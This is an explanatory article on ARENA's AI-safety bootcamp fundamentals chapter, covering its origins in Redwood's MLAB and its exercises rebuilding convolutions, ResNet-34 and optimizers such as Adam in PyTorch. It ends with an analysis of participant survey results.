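# ARENA's fundamentals chapter: rebuilding CNNs, ResNets and optimizers in PyTorch as training for AI safety research

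## From Redwood's 2022 bootcamps to ARENA's first chapter

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a London bootcamp that teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to work on AI safety. It lasts four to five weeks, and its exercises are free online. ARENA scheduled its ninth run for 5 October to 6 November 2026 and expected around 30 participants. After an opening week on fundamentals, participants move on to transformers (the network design behind today's language models) and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. They then cover reinforcement learning and model evaluations and do a one-week project.

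In ARENA's fundamentals chapter, numbered chapter 0, learners write code they could import from standard libraries in one line. They build the convolutions of an image-recognition network, assemble a deep network called a ResNet, write optimizers such as SGD and Adam, and program the procedure that computes gradients. The reasons for rewriting this code come mostly from two bootcamps that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, ran in 2022.

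### Networks and training

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. In f(x; w), x is the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and w is the set of weights, which may number in the thousands or many billions. The output might be a score for each of a thousand categories of object. Random weights produce useless scores, and training means searching for weights that produce better ones.

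That search requires a loss, a single number that is small when the output is close to the right answer and large when it is far off. The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives, one per weight. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Moving every weight in the direction opposite to its derivative therefore lowers the loss, as long as the steps are small enough.

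A network with a single weight is enough to show the arithmetic. Let f(x; w) = wx, with w = 3, an input of 2 and a right answer of 10. One round of training has four steps:

1. The forward pass computes the output, 3 × 2 = 6.
2. The loss, here the squared error, comes to (6 − 10)² = 16.
3. The backward pass applies the chain rule from the loss back towards the weight. The loss changes at a rate of 2 × (6 − 10) = −8 per unit of output, and the output changes at a rate of 2 per unit of weight, so the derivative is −8 × 2 = −16.
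4. The update subtracts the derivative times a small number, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises from 3 to 3.8.

The output is now 7.6 and the loss has dropped to 5.76. Training repeats this loop over many examples. In a network with many layers, step 3 is called backpropagation. Each layer multiplies the derivative from the layer after it by its own local derivative and passes the result to the layer before it. The rule in step 4 is the optimizer. Its simplest form is w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is the learning rate and ∇L(w) is the gradient. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses this rule but estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples.

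PyTorch, the Python library in which researchers write most neural-network code, has a ready-made part for every step of training. Its basic object is the tensor, an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. PyTorch records the operations on its tensors, so one command (`loss.backward()`) computes every gradient. Modules hold a layer's weights and can contain other modules, and optimizer objects update the weights. A complete training loop takes about five lines. People can train networks for a living without learning how any of these parts work, so anyone who designs a bootcamp has to decide how much of that to teach.

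### MLAB

*Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (Habryka and Buck, 2021) invited about 20 people to three weeks of training in January 2022. "Buck" is Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy. Shlegeris had studied at App Academy, and MLAB has much in common with the school. Redwood and Lightcone Infrastructure, the joint organisers, planned a first week in which people would learn PyTorch's basic operations and use them to reimplement common network parts and optimization algorithms.

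In the end, 28 people took part. In *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, Buck and Nadeau (2022) then announced a second run for August 2022, with room for about 40. They wanted strong programmers with about a year of university-level applied mathematics, enough to know what an eigenvector was and do basic vector calculus. They did not require machine learning experience. Participants could expect about eight hours of pair programming a day, five days a week with an optional sixth, plus lectures and readings. Redwood Research warned that not everyone would finish every part, and preferred deep understanding to finishing everything.

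The bootcamp covered the fundamentals in some preparatory work on array programming and in the first of its three weeks. In January, participants began by writing a renderer, a program that computes a picture of a scene, to practise expressing mathematics through arrays. They then built a ResNet, writing every layer themselves, and loaded pretrained weights into it. This was a strict test of their code, because the weights give sensible outputs only if the layers do the same arithmetic as the originals. Next, they tried interpretability techniques on the network. Other exercises covered SGD and related optimizers, a search over training settings on remote machines, and a small clone of part of PyTorch, centred on backpropagation. On an optional day, participants wrote their own low-level GPU programs and compared their speed with PyTorch's.

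Asked how the bootcamp curriculum differed from what others might have built, Shlegeris said it was "way more focused on learning by implementing small things", where other courses might have people read papers or replicate whole papers at once. His reason was that small exercises give faster feedback. Someone who writes a single layer can find out within minutes whether it is right, while someone replicating a paper may work for days, get a poor result and not know which of twenty parts caused it. Shlegeris conceded that the choice also partly reflected opinions about machine-learning research that he called slightly unusual in the field, but he thought the best curriculum for jobs outside Redwood would not look very different.

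The January participants were surprised that the bootcamp's main curriculum included so little about alignment, since alignment was its purpose. Redwood argued that alignment research on machine-learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people might as well study the systems first and apply the knowledge later. The exception was interpretability, which the organisers included throughout because they thought it was a good way to understand the systems better.

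The evidence that this worked is favourable but thin, and all of it comes from Redwood's own advertisement for the next run. In the closing survey, many people said they were surprised by how much they liked the focus on implementing, and several who had worried that they already knew too much found the content valuable. Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants, though about two-thirds of those attending were students who could not take a job straight away. The hires are stronger evidence than the survey because Redwood had watched these people work for weeks, but they don't show whether the from-scratch exercises made the difference or Redwood had picked able people to begin with.

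The argument from fast feedback is also incomplete. It supports small tasks, but doesn't by itself favour rebuilding parts that a library already contains over, say, small experiments that use those parts. Rebuilding is convenient, though, because the library's version serves as an exact answer key. ARENA's organisers later gave another argument for it.

### From MLAB to ARENA

Redwood Research lists no MLAB after August 2022 and no plans for another, but it offers the curriculum on request. Other people continued to use the material. A winter offshoot, WMLB, ran in Boston in early 2023. Rio P announced a two-week version in Oxford for about ten participants, with one day each for the renderer, the ResNet, backpropagation, and optimizers with hyperparameter search. ML for Good's *ML4G 2.0*, a bootcamp for beginners with more time for governance and strategy, drew on both MLAB and ARENA.

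The longest-lasting of these descendants is ARENA, founded by Callum McDougall. He had heard at least one of the research talks at MLAB 2 and later explained the same research to participants in Boston. ARENA's beginnings are poorly documented. In *ARENA-work*, a public collection of exercises, Rushing dates a virtual ARENA programme to October to December 2022, beginning weeks after MLAB 2 ended.

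The second iteration, ARENA 2.0, ran in London from 22 May to 30 June 2023 and is much better documented. In their report on it, O'Rourke and McDougall wrote that the curriculum drew on MLAB, Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum and feedback from the first ARENA. Hilton, an alignment researcher, published his curriculum in July 2022. He chose its papers and exercises for their relevance to aligning large language models, and wrote it for newcomers to deep learning who already knew the basics. He expected most of them to find it difficult without a mentor.

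O'Rourke and McDougall did not say which sources each chapter drew on, but the fundamentals chapter fairly clearly drew on MLAB. McDougall has credited everyone who worked on the two MLABs with exercises that underlie most of ARENA's first chapter, and a curriculum that presupposes the basics is an unlikely source for a chapter that teaches them. When a WMLB graduate asked in April 2023 where to join the course, ARENA replied that the first week of WMLB and MLAB "maps quite closely" onto its own and suggested starting partway through the second week.

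The 2023 version of the chapter took five days, and O'Rourke and McDougall listed it under the name "Prerequisites". ARENA made all of it compulsory, whereas half of the eight days on transformers were optional. The published outlines line up like this:

| Subject | MLAB, January 2022 | Oxford version | ARENA 2.0, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array programming | Preparatory work, then a renderer | Preparatory exercises, then a simple raytracer | Preparatory notebook, then "PyTorch basics" |
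| Image networks | ResNet with every layer written by hand and trained weights loaded | ResNet | One- and two-dimensional convolutions; ResNet with loaded weights, then further training on a classification task |
| Optimizers | SGD and others; remote search over settings | Optimizers; search over settings | Optimization; search over settings with the tool Weights and Biases |
| Backpropagation | Small clone of part of PyTorch | Own backpropagation framework | Own backpropagation mechanism |
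| Graphics-chip programming | Optional day | None | None in this chapter |
| Working habits | None listed | None | PyTorch Lightning (a library that shortens training code), type checking, debugging, use of GPT models |

The two curricula match at the level of subjects. ARENA's 2023 outline does not list a renderer, although one would fit under "PyTorch basics". Redwood never released MLAB's exercises publicly, so outsiders cannot easily tell which ones McDougall kept, rewrote or dropped. The clearest additions, in the last row, concern everyday coding more than the theory of networks.

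O'Rourke and McDougall justified the approach by arguing that the field was short of hands-on engineering experience, which they called "a massive bottleneck" for starting a career in AI safety. They also reported that their participants had not encountered transformers in their undergraduate courses. As at MLAB, they emphasized exercises so that people could use a skill rather than just read about it. At the end of the course, 14 of 16 respondents strongly agreed, and the other two agreed, that they had gained practical skills they would need in their ideal job. This result covers the whole six weeks and doesn't measure the effect of the first five days in particular.

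Participants' complaints are stronger evidence for the from-scratch method. Those who had hoped to learn about training at scale, or about reinforcement learning from human feedback (a way of training language models on people's judgments), felt they had learned only a little. They wanted to work from first principles, but the libraries they used in those parts of the course hid details that the organisers considered crucial for understanding. O'Rourke and McDougall decided to have people implement more from scratch there. Redwood's account lacks this argument for working from scratch, which came from learners who had tried both approaches in one course. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the organisers attributed much of the fall in ratings to the later chapters having been tested less with users than the first two.

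McDougall and O'Rourke kept most of the fundamentals chapter for ARENA 3.0, planned for January 2024, and let experienced participants skip it (*AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)*, 2023). They replaced some exercises on array strides, which determine how a computer steps through an array in memory, with material on GANs and VAEs, two kinds of image-generating network. McDougall was a teaching assistant throughout that run. ARENA had a new team for its fourth iteration later in 2024. Chloe Li led the programme and shared the curriculum design with James Hindmarch.

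### How McDougall makes exercises

In July 2024 McDougall published an account of how he builds new material. He starts from something concrete, preferably code that already runs. He then replicates the main results in a notebook, often over one intense weekend, and writes himself explanations of anything he doesn't understand. On a second pass he turns the notebook into exercises. Each exercise should test one idea, and the points where he got stuck are likely to become hints. He also wants a section to end in a result such as a plot or language model output, which he finds more satisfying than passing a test.

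In one example of the second pass, McDougall was working from another team's notebook on how networks pack many features into few dimensions. He found that a plotting function contained the calculation of a feature's "dimensionality". A student running the notebook would have got the graph without learning the idea, so he made the calculation a separate exercise. Rebuilding a PyTorch layer follows the same logic, since students write code that the library would otherwise hide from them.

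His worked examples all come from the interpretability material, where he had papers and demonstration notebooks to start from. He also thinks a good set of exercises should cover an active area of research, but he exempts the first chapter because its purpose is to establish theory and lay groundwork. The chapter should therefore be judged by what learners can do afterwards, even though its image networks are no longer new. The exemption also leaves little reason to change the topics. The six that ARENA listed for the fundamentals week in 2026 are the same six that McDougall and O'Rourke listed in November 2023, and the accompanying paragraph still includes an offer of help with "using GPT-3 and 4 to streamline your learning".

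## What learners build: convolutions, a ResNet and the Adam optimizer

The fundamentals chapter's exercises have changed since 2023, though its topics are nearly the same. The exercises now fill six notebooks, which mix explanation with code for learners to complete and run. The notebooks are numbered 0.0 to 0.5, one for each day, according to arena-in-12-weeks' *Foundations through one digit classifier*, part of an anonymous study guide that takes pairs of learners through them.

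The image classifiers and the optimizers take up days 0.2 and 0.3. On day 0.0 learners practise handling tensors, and ARENA sends participants about eight hours of this kind of preparatory work a few weeks before the bootcamp. On day 0.1 they write a renderer that works out whether rays hit objects. Arena-in-12-weeks' *Backprop from scratch* describes day 0.4, when learners write the derivative rule for each basic operation and an engine that applies the rules in reverse order, and compare the gradients with PyTorch's. Day 0.5 covers VAEs and GANs, which are networks that generate images.

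### A digit classifier

Day 0.2 begins with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in grayscale, each 28 pixels wide and 28 high. The first network has four steps:

1. Flatten turns the image into a list of 28 × 28 = 784 numbers.
2. A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is a grid of 100 × 784 weights and b is a list of 100 offsets called biases. The result is 100 numbers.
3. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero.
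4. Another linear layer turns the 100 numbers into 10 scores, one per digit. The highest score is the prediction.

Together the two linear layers have 78,400 + 100 + 1,000 + 10 = 79,510 adjustable numbers, of which 110 are biases. Without ReLU, most of them would be redundant. W₂(W₁x) equals (W₂W₁)x, so a single linear layer could do anything the two can do.

It isn't quite clear how much of this learners now write themselves. arena-in-12-weeks' *Your first neural network* has them implement ReLU, Linear, Flatten and the network that combines them. In *Foundations through one digit classifier*, however, Flatten is provided, and writing ReLU and Linear without the supplied answers is optional. ARENA may have changed the notebook between the writing of the two pages.

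A learner who writes Linear has to reproduce PyTorch's conventions as well as the mathematics. The tests compare the layer's output with that of PyTorch's linear function on the same input. They also check the starting weights, which must come from a uniform distribution between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. For 784 inputs the limit is 1/28, or about 0.036. Each output is a sum of n products, so the limit keeps wide layers from producing very large sums. Other starting ranges would also be reasonable, but they can fail the test.

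Some mistakes produce no error message. PyTorch finds a module's weights only if the programmer has wrapped them in the `Parameter` class. If the weights are stored in an ordinary tensor, the layer still computes an output, but the optimizer never receives them, so they never change. Learners can catch this by printing a weight before and after an update.

They then train the network and add a validation loop, which measures accuracy on images not used for training. According to arena-in-12-weeks, accuracy should exceed 80% after one pass through the training images and usually reach about 95% or more after three.

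### Convolution by strides

Flattening an image discards its layout. If a digit moves one pixel to the right, the network applies different weights to its strokes, so it has to learn the same shape again in each position. A convolution avoids this by sliding one small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the kernel by the patch underneath, entry by entry, and adds up the products.

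A short way to program this uses strides, the number of places to move in memory for each step along an axis. Take a 4 × 4 image holding the numbers 0 to 15:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |

The computer stores it as a single run of 16 numbers, so one step down means moving 4 places and one step right means moving 1. A 2 × 2 kernel fits in 3 × 3 positions. PyTorch can present the same memory as a tensor of shape (3, 3, 2, 2), in which the first two axes choose the position of the patch and the last two choose an entry within it. Moving the patch down and moving down within the patch both cost 4 places, so the strides are (4, 1, 4, 1):

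```python
image = torch.arange(16.).reshape(4, 4)
kernel = torch.tensor([[1., 0.], [0., -1.]])
patches = image.as_strided(size=(3, 3, 2, 2), stride=(4, 1, 4, 1))
output = torch.einsum("ijab,ab->ij", patches, kernel)
```

The last line multiplies every patch by the kernel and sums over the axes a and b. The top-left patch holds 0, 1, 4 and 5, so its result is 1×0 + 0×1 + 0×4 − 1×5 = −5. The kernel subtracts each patch's bottom-right number from its top-left one, which gives −5 for all nine patches in this image. The patches have 36 entries in total, but PyTorch reads them all from the original 16 numbers without copying them.

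Strictly speaking, this operation is cross-correlation. Mathematical convolution rotates the kernel by 180 degrees first, which would give +5 here. Codemia's *CNNs and Residual Learning* points out that PyTorch still calls the operation convolution.

Learners also need to predict the size of the output. For an image n pixels wide, a kernel k wide, p pixels of zeros added on each side and a kernel that moves s pixels at a time, the width is

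⌊(n + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The example gives (4 − 2)/1 + 1 = 3. Confusingly, s is also called the stride. Setting it to 2 would double the first two memory strides, to (8, 2, 4, 1), and leave a 2 × 2 output.

In 2023, ARENA advertised writing one- and two-dimensional convolutions as one of the chapter's highlights. *ARENA learning experience*, a self-study log, describes a CNN exercise set that taught strides and a separate set on ResNets. The notebook for day 0.2 now combines the two subjects and puts "convolutions from scratch" in a bonus section, according to arena-in-12-weeks. *From flat pixels to trainable feature hierarchies*, another outside guide to the day, also treats the stride exercises as an appendix. In the main exercises, learners write a convolution module that holds the kernel's weights and can use PyTorch's function for the sliding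 and multiplying. They can therefore finish the ResNet without programming the convolution operation themselves. Making this work optional continues the cuts to stride exercises that began with ARENA 3.0.

### Batch normalisation

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, addressed a difficulty in training deep networks. Every update to an early layer changes the numbers that later layers receive, so those layers have to keep adjusting. Their remedy was to rescale the numbers inside the network. In an image network this happens separately for each channel, the map of outputs that one kernel produces:

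y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance across all images in the batch and all positions, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β during training, so it can give the channel a different scale and centre if that lowers the loss. A channel holding 2, 4, 6 and 8 has a mean of 5 and a variance of 5, so with γ = 1 and β = 0 the outputs are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With batch normalization, Ioffe and Szegedy matched one image classifier's original accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps.

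The layer needs two modes. In training mode it uses the current batch's mean and variance and updates a running average of each. In evaluation mode it uses the running averages, so the prediction for one photograph doesn't depend on the others in the batch. PyTorch saves the running averages with the model, but the optimizer doesn't update them. *Residual Networks*, a teaching page, counts 128 trained numbers and 128 running statistics in a layer with 64 channels. Learners write both modes, and forgetting to switch between them is easy to miss because the network still runs.

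### The skip path and ResNet-34

Even with normalisation, adding layers could make a network less accurate. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared ordinary networks of 18 and 34 layers trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The 34-layer network misclassified 28.54% of new photographs, against 27.94% for the 18-layer one. It also did worse on the photographs it was trained on, so overfitting wasn't the reason. In principle the extra layers could have passed their input on unchanged and matched the shallower network, but training failed to find that solution.

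He and colleagues therefore added each block's input to its output. If F(x) is what the block's layers compute, the block returns

y = x + F(x)

Training now only has to push F(x) towards zero for the layers to pass their input on. With these skip paths, the 18-layer network had an error of 27.88% and the 34-layer network 25.03%.

*From flat pixels to trainable feature hierarchies* explains the improvement through gradients. The derivative of x + F(x) is 1 + F′(x), and the 1 gives the gradient a direct route back through the block. The arithmetic is correct, but it may not explain why the ordinary networks failed. Kaiming He and colleagues found that the gradients in those networks were a healthy size, so they thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause. They suspected extremely slow convergence but left the question open.

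ResNet-34, which learners assemble from their own modules, has this layout for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels:

| Part | Contents | Channels | Output size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening layer | One 7×7 convolution, moving 2 pixels at a time | 64 | 112 × 112 |
| Max pooling | Keeps the largest value in each 3×3 patch | 64 | 56 × 56 |
| Group 1 | 3 blocks | 64 | 56 × 56 |
| Group 2 | 4 blocks | 128 | 28 × 28 |
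| Group 3 | 6 blocks | 256 | 14 × 14 |
| Group 4 | 3 blocks | 512 | 7 × 7 |
| Final layer | Average of each channel, then a linear layer | None | 1,000 scores |

Each block has two 3×3 convolutions, so the 16 blocks contain 32 layers, and the opening and final layers bring the total to 34. The first block in each of groups 2, 3 and 4 halves the width of the map and doubles the number of channels, so its input has a different shape from F(x) and the two can't be added. In those three blocks, learners put a 1×1 convolution and a batch normalisation on the skip path to make the shapes match.

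### Why loading the weights is a strict test

Learners copy ResNet-34's roughly 21.8 million trained parameters from torchvision, PyTorch's companion library for images, instead of training the network themselves. They then run their network on sample photographs. If the code is right, the network correctly identifies what is in each photograph.

Testing the network with torchvision's pretrained weights catches mistakes that training would hide. If a learner left out one ReLU and trained from random weights, the network would adapt to the missing step and might still reach a respectable accuracy, so the learner would have no reason to look for a bug. A missing ReLU or forgotten skip path changes the input to every later layer, and because the torchvision weights are fixed, the predictions are likely to get worse.

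The order in which a learner declares a module's parts also matters. PyTorch lists the module's weights and running statistics in that order, and the copying works only if both models' lists match. If a learner declares the skip path of a group's first block before the main path, the shapes don't match and the copy fails, which makes the mistake easy to find. If a learner instead declares the two convolutions in the wrong order in a block that keeps its shape, the copy succeeds because both have weights of the same shape, and the only symptom is bad predictions.

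The test runs in evaluation mode, so it doesn't check whether batch normalisation works in training mode. It doesn't check the starting weights either. It could also miss a small numerical error, such as a slightly wrong ε, that leaves every label correct. Comparing all 1,000 scores with torchvision's would be stricter than checking a handful of labels.

In another bonus section, learners reuse the finished network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They freeze the copied weights, replace the final layer with one that gives ten scores, and train only that layer, which has 512 × 10 + 10 = 5,130 parameters.

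### Four optimizers

On day 0.2, learners use an optimizer without studying how it works. On day 0.3, they write SGD with momentum, RMSprop, Adam and AdamW themselves, according to arena-in-12-weeks' *How training actually works*. In the update rules below, w is a weight, g its gradient, η the learning rate and t the step number. All running values start at zero, and the decimals are common settings.

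| Optimizer | Running values | Change to the weight |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | v ← 0.9v + g | w ← w − ηv |
| RMSprop | s ← 0.99s + 0.01g² | w ← w − ηg/(√s + ε) |
| Adam | m ← 0.9m + 0.1g and s ← 0.999s + 0.001g² | w ← w − ηm̂/(√ŝ + ε) |
| AdamW | Same as Adam | w ← w − ηλw − ηm̂/(√ŝ + ε) |

The hats mark a correction for starting at zero: m̂ = m/(1 − 0.9ᵗ) and ŝ = s/(1 − 0.999ᵗ).

The textbook chapter *Momentum, RMSProp, and Adam* credits Boris Polyak with introducing momentum in 1964, by analogy with a heavy ball rolling downhill. Momentum helps when the loss forms a long, narrow valley. Gradients across the valley keep changing sign and cancel out in v, while those along it point the same way and build up to as much as ten times a single gradient. Momentum can also overshoot the minimum. With the loss x², a start at x = 5 and a learning rate of 0.1, plain SGD moves x to 4.0,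 3.2 and 2.56. With momentum, x goes to 4.0, 2.3 and 0.31, then overshoots to −1.54. The first step is the same in both cases, so code that left out momentum would pass a test that ran only one step.

RMSprop helps a single learning rate suit weights whose gradients differ greatly in size. It divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba's Adam (2014) combines this with a form of momentum.

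Take two weights with gradients of 0.1 and 10 and a learning rate of 0.001. Plain SGD would move them by 0.0001 and 0.01, a hundredfold difference. For the smaller gradient, Adam's first step goes as follows:

1. m = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the correction divides it by 1 − 0.9, so m̂ = 0.1.
2. s = 0.001 × 0.1² = 0.00001, and the correction divides it by 1 − 0.999, so ŝ = 0.01.
3. The ratio m̂/√ŝ is 0.1/0.1 = 1, and the weight moves by 0.001.

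For the gradient of 10, m̂ is 10 and √ŝ is 10, so that weight also moves by about 0.001. Without the corrections, the ratio would be 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2, and both first steps would be more than three times as large.

If a gradient keeps its size but flips its sign on the second step, Adam takes only a small step, whatever that size is. For the smaller gradient, m becomes 0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.001. Dividing by 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 gives m̂ ≈ −0.0053, while √ŝ is still 0.1, so the weight moves back by only about 5% of the learning rate. If the gradient had kept its sign, the weight would have moved by the full 0.001 again.

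AdamW changes how Adam handles weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step to discourage large values. The usual method adds λw to the gradient of each weight w, where λ is a small constant. Adam then divides this term by √ŝ, so weights with large gradients shrink less. For a weight of 1, with λ = 0.01 and the same learning rate, decay removes roughly 0.0001 per step if the gradients are usually around 0.1, but only 0.000001 if they are around 10. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter proposed AdamW, which applies the decay separately from the gradient and so removes 0.00001 per step in both cases. The notes *Optimization algorithms* call this a meaningful improvement for transformers.

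Learners test their optimizers and then plot each optimizer's path across awkwardly shaped loss surfaces, where the zigzags of plain SGD are easy to see. If a test fails, arena-in-12-weeks advises pairs to compare the update equations line by line before changing any code. This is sensible because an incorrect optimizer often still lowers the loss.

The rest of day 0.3 is closer to ordinary engineering. In one section, learners fine-tune a ResNet on CIFAR-10, record each run with the tool Weights and Biases, and launch a sweep, which is a set of runs with different learning rates and other settings. Another section introduces distributed training, in which several processors typically compute gradients on different examples and average them before each update. The study guide treats both sections as optional.

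### What carries over to transformers

In the following week participants build their own GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by nesting modules as they did for the ResNet. A ResNet contains groups, which contain blocks, which contain convolutions. GPT-2 is a transformer, and its blocks contain attention layers, which move information between words, and small networks much like the digit classifier. Participants also use AdamW again.

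Keeping track of shapes carries over from images to text. A batch of images has axes for image, channel, height and width, and a batch of text typically has axes for passage, position and feature, but a shape mismatch is the same sort of bug in both. In arena-in-12-weeks, one partner says the input and output shapes aloud before each module test while the other types.

Convolution is much less useful there because GPT-2 has no kernels sliding over an image, but it does help with reading some interpretability research. A shorter edition of the notebook *Your first neural network* lists *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits*, an article about the pattern detectors inside trained vision networks, as recommended reading. GPT-2 also uses layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales the features at each position using only their own mean and variance, so it needs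 no running averages and behaves the same way in training and evaluation.

The skip path is the most important idea to carry over from ResNets to transformers. A ResNet block applies ReLU after adding x and F(x), which sets any negative values in the sum to zero. GPT-2's blocks apply nothing after the addition, so the last block outputs the original input plus the output of every layer. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. They can split it into the contributions of individual layers, which the ReLUs in a ResNet make much harder.

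## An optional week: what learners have reported since 2024

The fundamentals chapter was compulsory at first, but by ARENA 4.0, in September 2024, ARENA listed the whole week as optional. It was still optional in the call for ARENA 9.0, the autumn 2026 run.

In that call, ARENA said participants could join a week late only if they couldn't attend otherwise and staff were confident they were already comfortable with the material. The rule in the call's question-and-answer section is looser, and participants can opt in or out based on their experience. In both places, ARENA recommends attending, even for people who know the fundamentals of deep learning.

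ARENA most likely made the week optional because it selects people through a coding test and interviews, so most of them arrive knowing some of the material. It describes the week as a refresher that gives everyone the tools for the other four weeks. Everyone receives the eight hours of preparation, which covers PyTorch, some linear algebra and einops, a library for rearranging tensors.

ARENA doesn't explain why people who already know the material should still attend. One participant in the London bootcamp suggested that keeping everyone on the same exercises makes it easier to pair people up for programming and lets teaching assistants prepare for the questions.

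Most people do attend. Over the five runs from ARENA 4.0 to 8.0, 119 of 144 participants took the fundamentals week, or 83%.

### What the surveys measured

At ARENA 4.0, participants rated their skills only in the subjects of the compulsory weeks. At ARENA 5.0, in spring 2025, participants also rated their PyTorch skills and their grasp of neural network basics out of 10, before the first day and again on the last. ARENA asked the same questions at its sixth run that autumn and at ARENA 7.0 and 8.0 in 2026.

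| Run | Attended week 0 | PyTorch, before and after | Network basics, before and after | Estimated time to learn week 0 alone | Favourite part of the curriculum | Enjoyment of whole bootcamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0, Sept–Oct 2024 | 25 of 33 | Not asked | Not asked | 2.3 weeks | Not reported | 9.1 |
| ARENA 5.0, Apr–May 2025 | 23 of 28 | 5.0 → 7.4 | 6.8 → 8.4 | 2.2 weeks | 3 of 28 | 9.3 |
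| ARENA 6.0, Sept–Oct 2025 | 23 of 27 | 5.1 → 7.1 | 6.8 → 8.0 | 2.5 weeks | 4 of 27 | 8.9 |
| ARENA 7.0, Jan–Feb 2026 | 23 of 29 | 4.9 → 7.4 | 6.2 → 8.7 | 1.6 weeks | 1 of 29 | 9.7 |
| ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 | 25 of 27 | 4.3 → 7.0 | 5.7 → 8.0 | 2.6 weeks | 5 of 26 | 8.8 |

The enjoyment scores are high, but readers can learn almost nothing about the fundamentals chapter from them. Between ARENA 6.0 and 7.0 the average rose from 8.9 to 9.7, although ARENA called the two programmes "essentially identical" in structure and listed the same topics for week 0. The participants were different, and ARENA had moved everyone into one building near the office, which participants liked. If the score can rise that far while the curriculum stays the same, a weak opening week could easily go unnoticed.

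The PyTorch ratings, which are more relevant, rose by 2.0 to 2.7 points in every run, and ARENA called the rise at ARENA 5.0 "particularly noteworthy". But participants took the second survey on the last day, after they had also spent weeks building transformers and reinforcement learning agents in PyTorch, so their ratings would probably have gone up even if they had all skipped the fundamentals.

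Some participants skipped week 0, but the averages include their answers too. ARENA notes that the week 0 figures for ARENA 7.0 include the six people who weren't there. Separate averages for the two groups would be useful but rough, because the people who skip presumably start with higher ratings and have less room to improve, and there were only 17 of them across the four runs. A simpler fix would be to ask the same two questions on the last day of week 0. Participants already fill in a two-minute feedback form every evening, so this would take very little time.

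Participants at ARENA 6.0 pointed out another weakness of self-ratings. As they learned more, they realised how much they hadn't known at the start. Someone might rate their PyTorch at 6 before the bootcamp and 7 after it, then decide that the 6 should have been a 4. The survey would show a gain of one point, but the person would now report a gain of three. ARENA acknowledged the problem and called it difficult to solve.

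At the next two runs, ARENA asked people to look back at their first answers. At ARENA 7.0, roughly equal numbers thought they had overestimated themselves, underestimated themselves and got it about right. At ARENA 8.0, most thought they had been broadly accurate, a sizeable minority thought they had rated themselves too low, and two thought they had rated themselves too high. So people don't seem to misjudge themselves consistently in one direction. But these are all self-assessments, and ARENA hasn't published a test of people's skills before and after the week.

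When asked for their favourite part of the curriculum, 13 of 110 participants across the four runs chose the fundamentals. More chose interpretability (40), reinforcement learning (28) and the final projects (20), and fewer chose model evaluations (9). This is a respectable result, given that the fundamentals week is a refresher and 17 people had skipped it.

Participants also estimated how long they would have needed to learn each week's material to the same standard alone. For the fundamentals, the averages ranged from 1.6 to 2.6 weeks. At ARENA 8.0, the estimate was slightly longer than the one for interpretability (2.4 weeks), which is usually the harder subject. This may be because that cohort gave itself the lowest starting marks of the four cohorts in both PyTorch and network basics.

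These estimates are guesses about something the participants hadn't tried, and at least one person who tried it was much faster. The 2023 self-study log *ARENA learning experience* records 8.7 hours on the whole chapter, including 2.3 on convolutions, 2.4 on the ResNet and 2.0 on optimizers. Bootcamp participants typically spend six or seven hours a day programming in pairs, or more than 30 hours over the week. The log's writer left out ray tracing and used an older version of the exercises, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The time evidently depends heavily on what people already know and how much of each notebook they do.

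The written comments are more specific than the ratings, though few are about this week. One participant at ARENA 5.0 said that broadcasting, PyTorch's way of combining tensors of different shapes, now felt "more like second nature" and that building basic networks was less intimidating. Another said that programming partners had helped cover gaps in knowledge of PyTorch and einops.

The most enthusiastic comment, quoted in the fundamentals section of ARENA's report on ARENA 8.0, is about the following week's transformer exercises. It comes from someone who "learned months of work in just a few hours" on the day spent building GPT-2.

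### Studying the chapter alone

People who work through the free materials at home have to decide for themselves what to skip, and some have explained their choices. The most detailed advice comes from someone who had just finished the London bootcamp in 2025 and wrote a guide for independent learners. The guide goes through the chapter day by day:

| Day | Advice | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0, handling tensors | Do it, but don't try to learn everything | It takes more than a day, and there is far more material than the later exercises need |
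| 0.1, ray tracing | Skip | It is overkill for anyone who has worked through day 0.0 |
| 0.2, CNNs and ResNets | Do all of it except the bonus sections | Nesting modules and writing batch normalisation prepare learners for building a transformer |
| 0.3, optimizers | Optional | It is valuable to see that Adam takes only a few lines, but learners can treat optimizers as black boxes |
| 0.4, backpropagation | Optional | It is conceptually important, but learners can treat this as a black box as well |
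| 0.5, VAEs and GANs | Optional | Later exercises don't depend on it, though it is good practice |

For day 0.3, the guide recommends doing the Weights and Biases exercises but looking at the solutions freely, since logging a training run involves no difficult ideas. It recommends skipping distributed training, which it calls poorly explained and unnecessary for the rest of the course.

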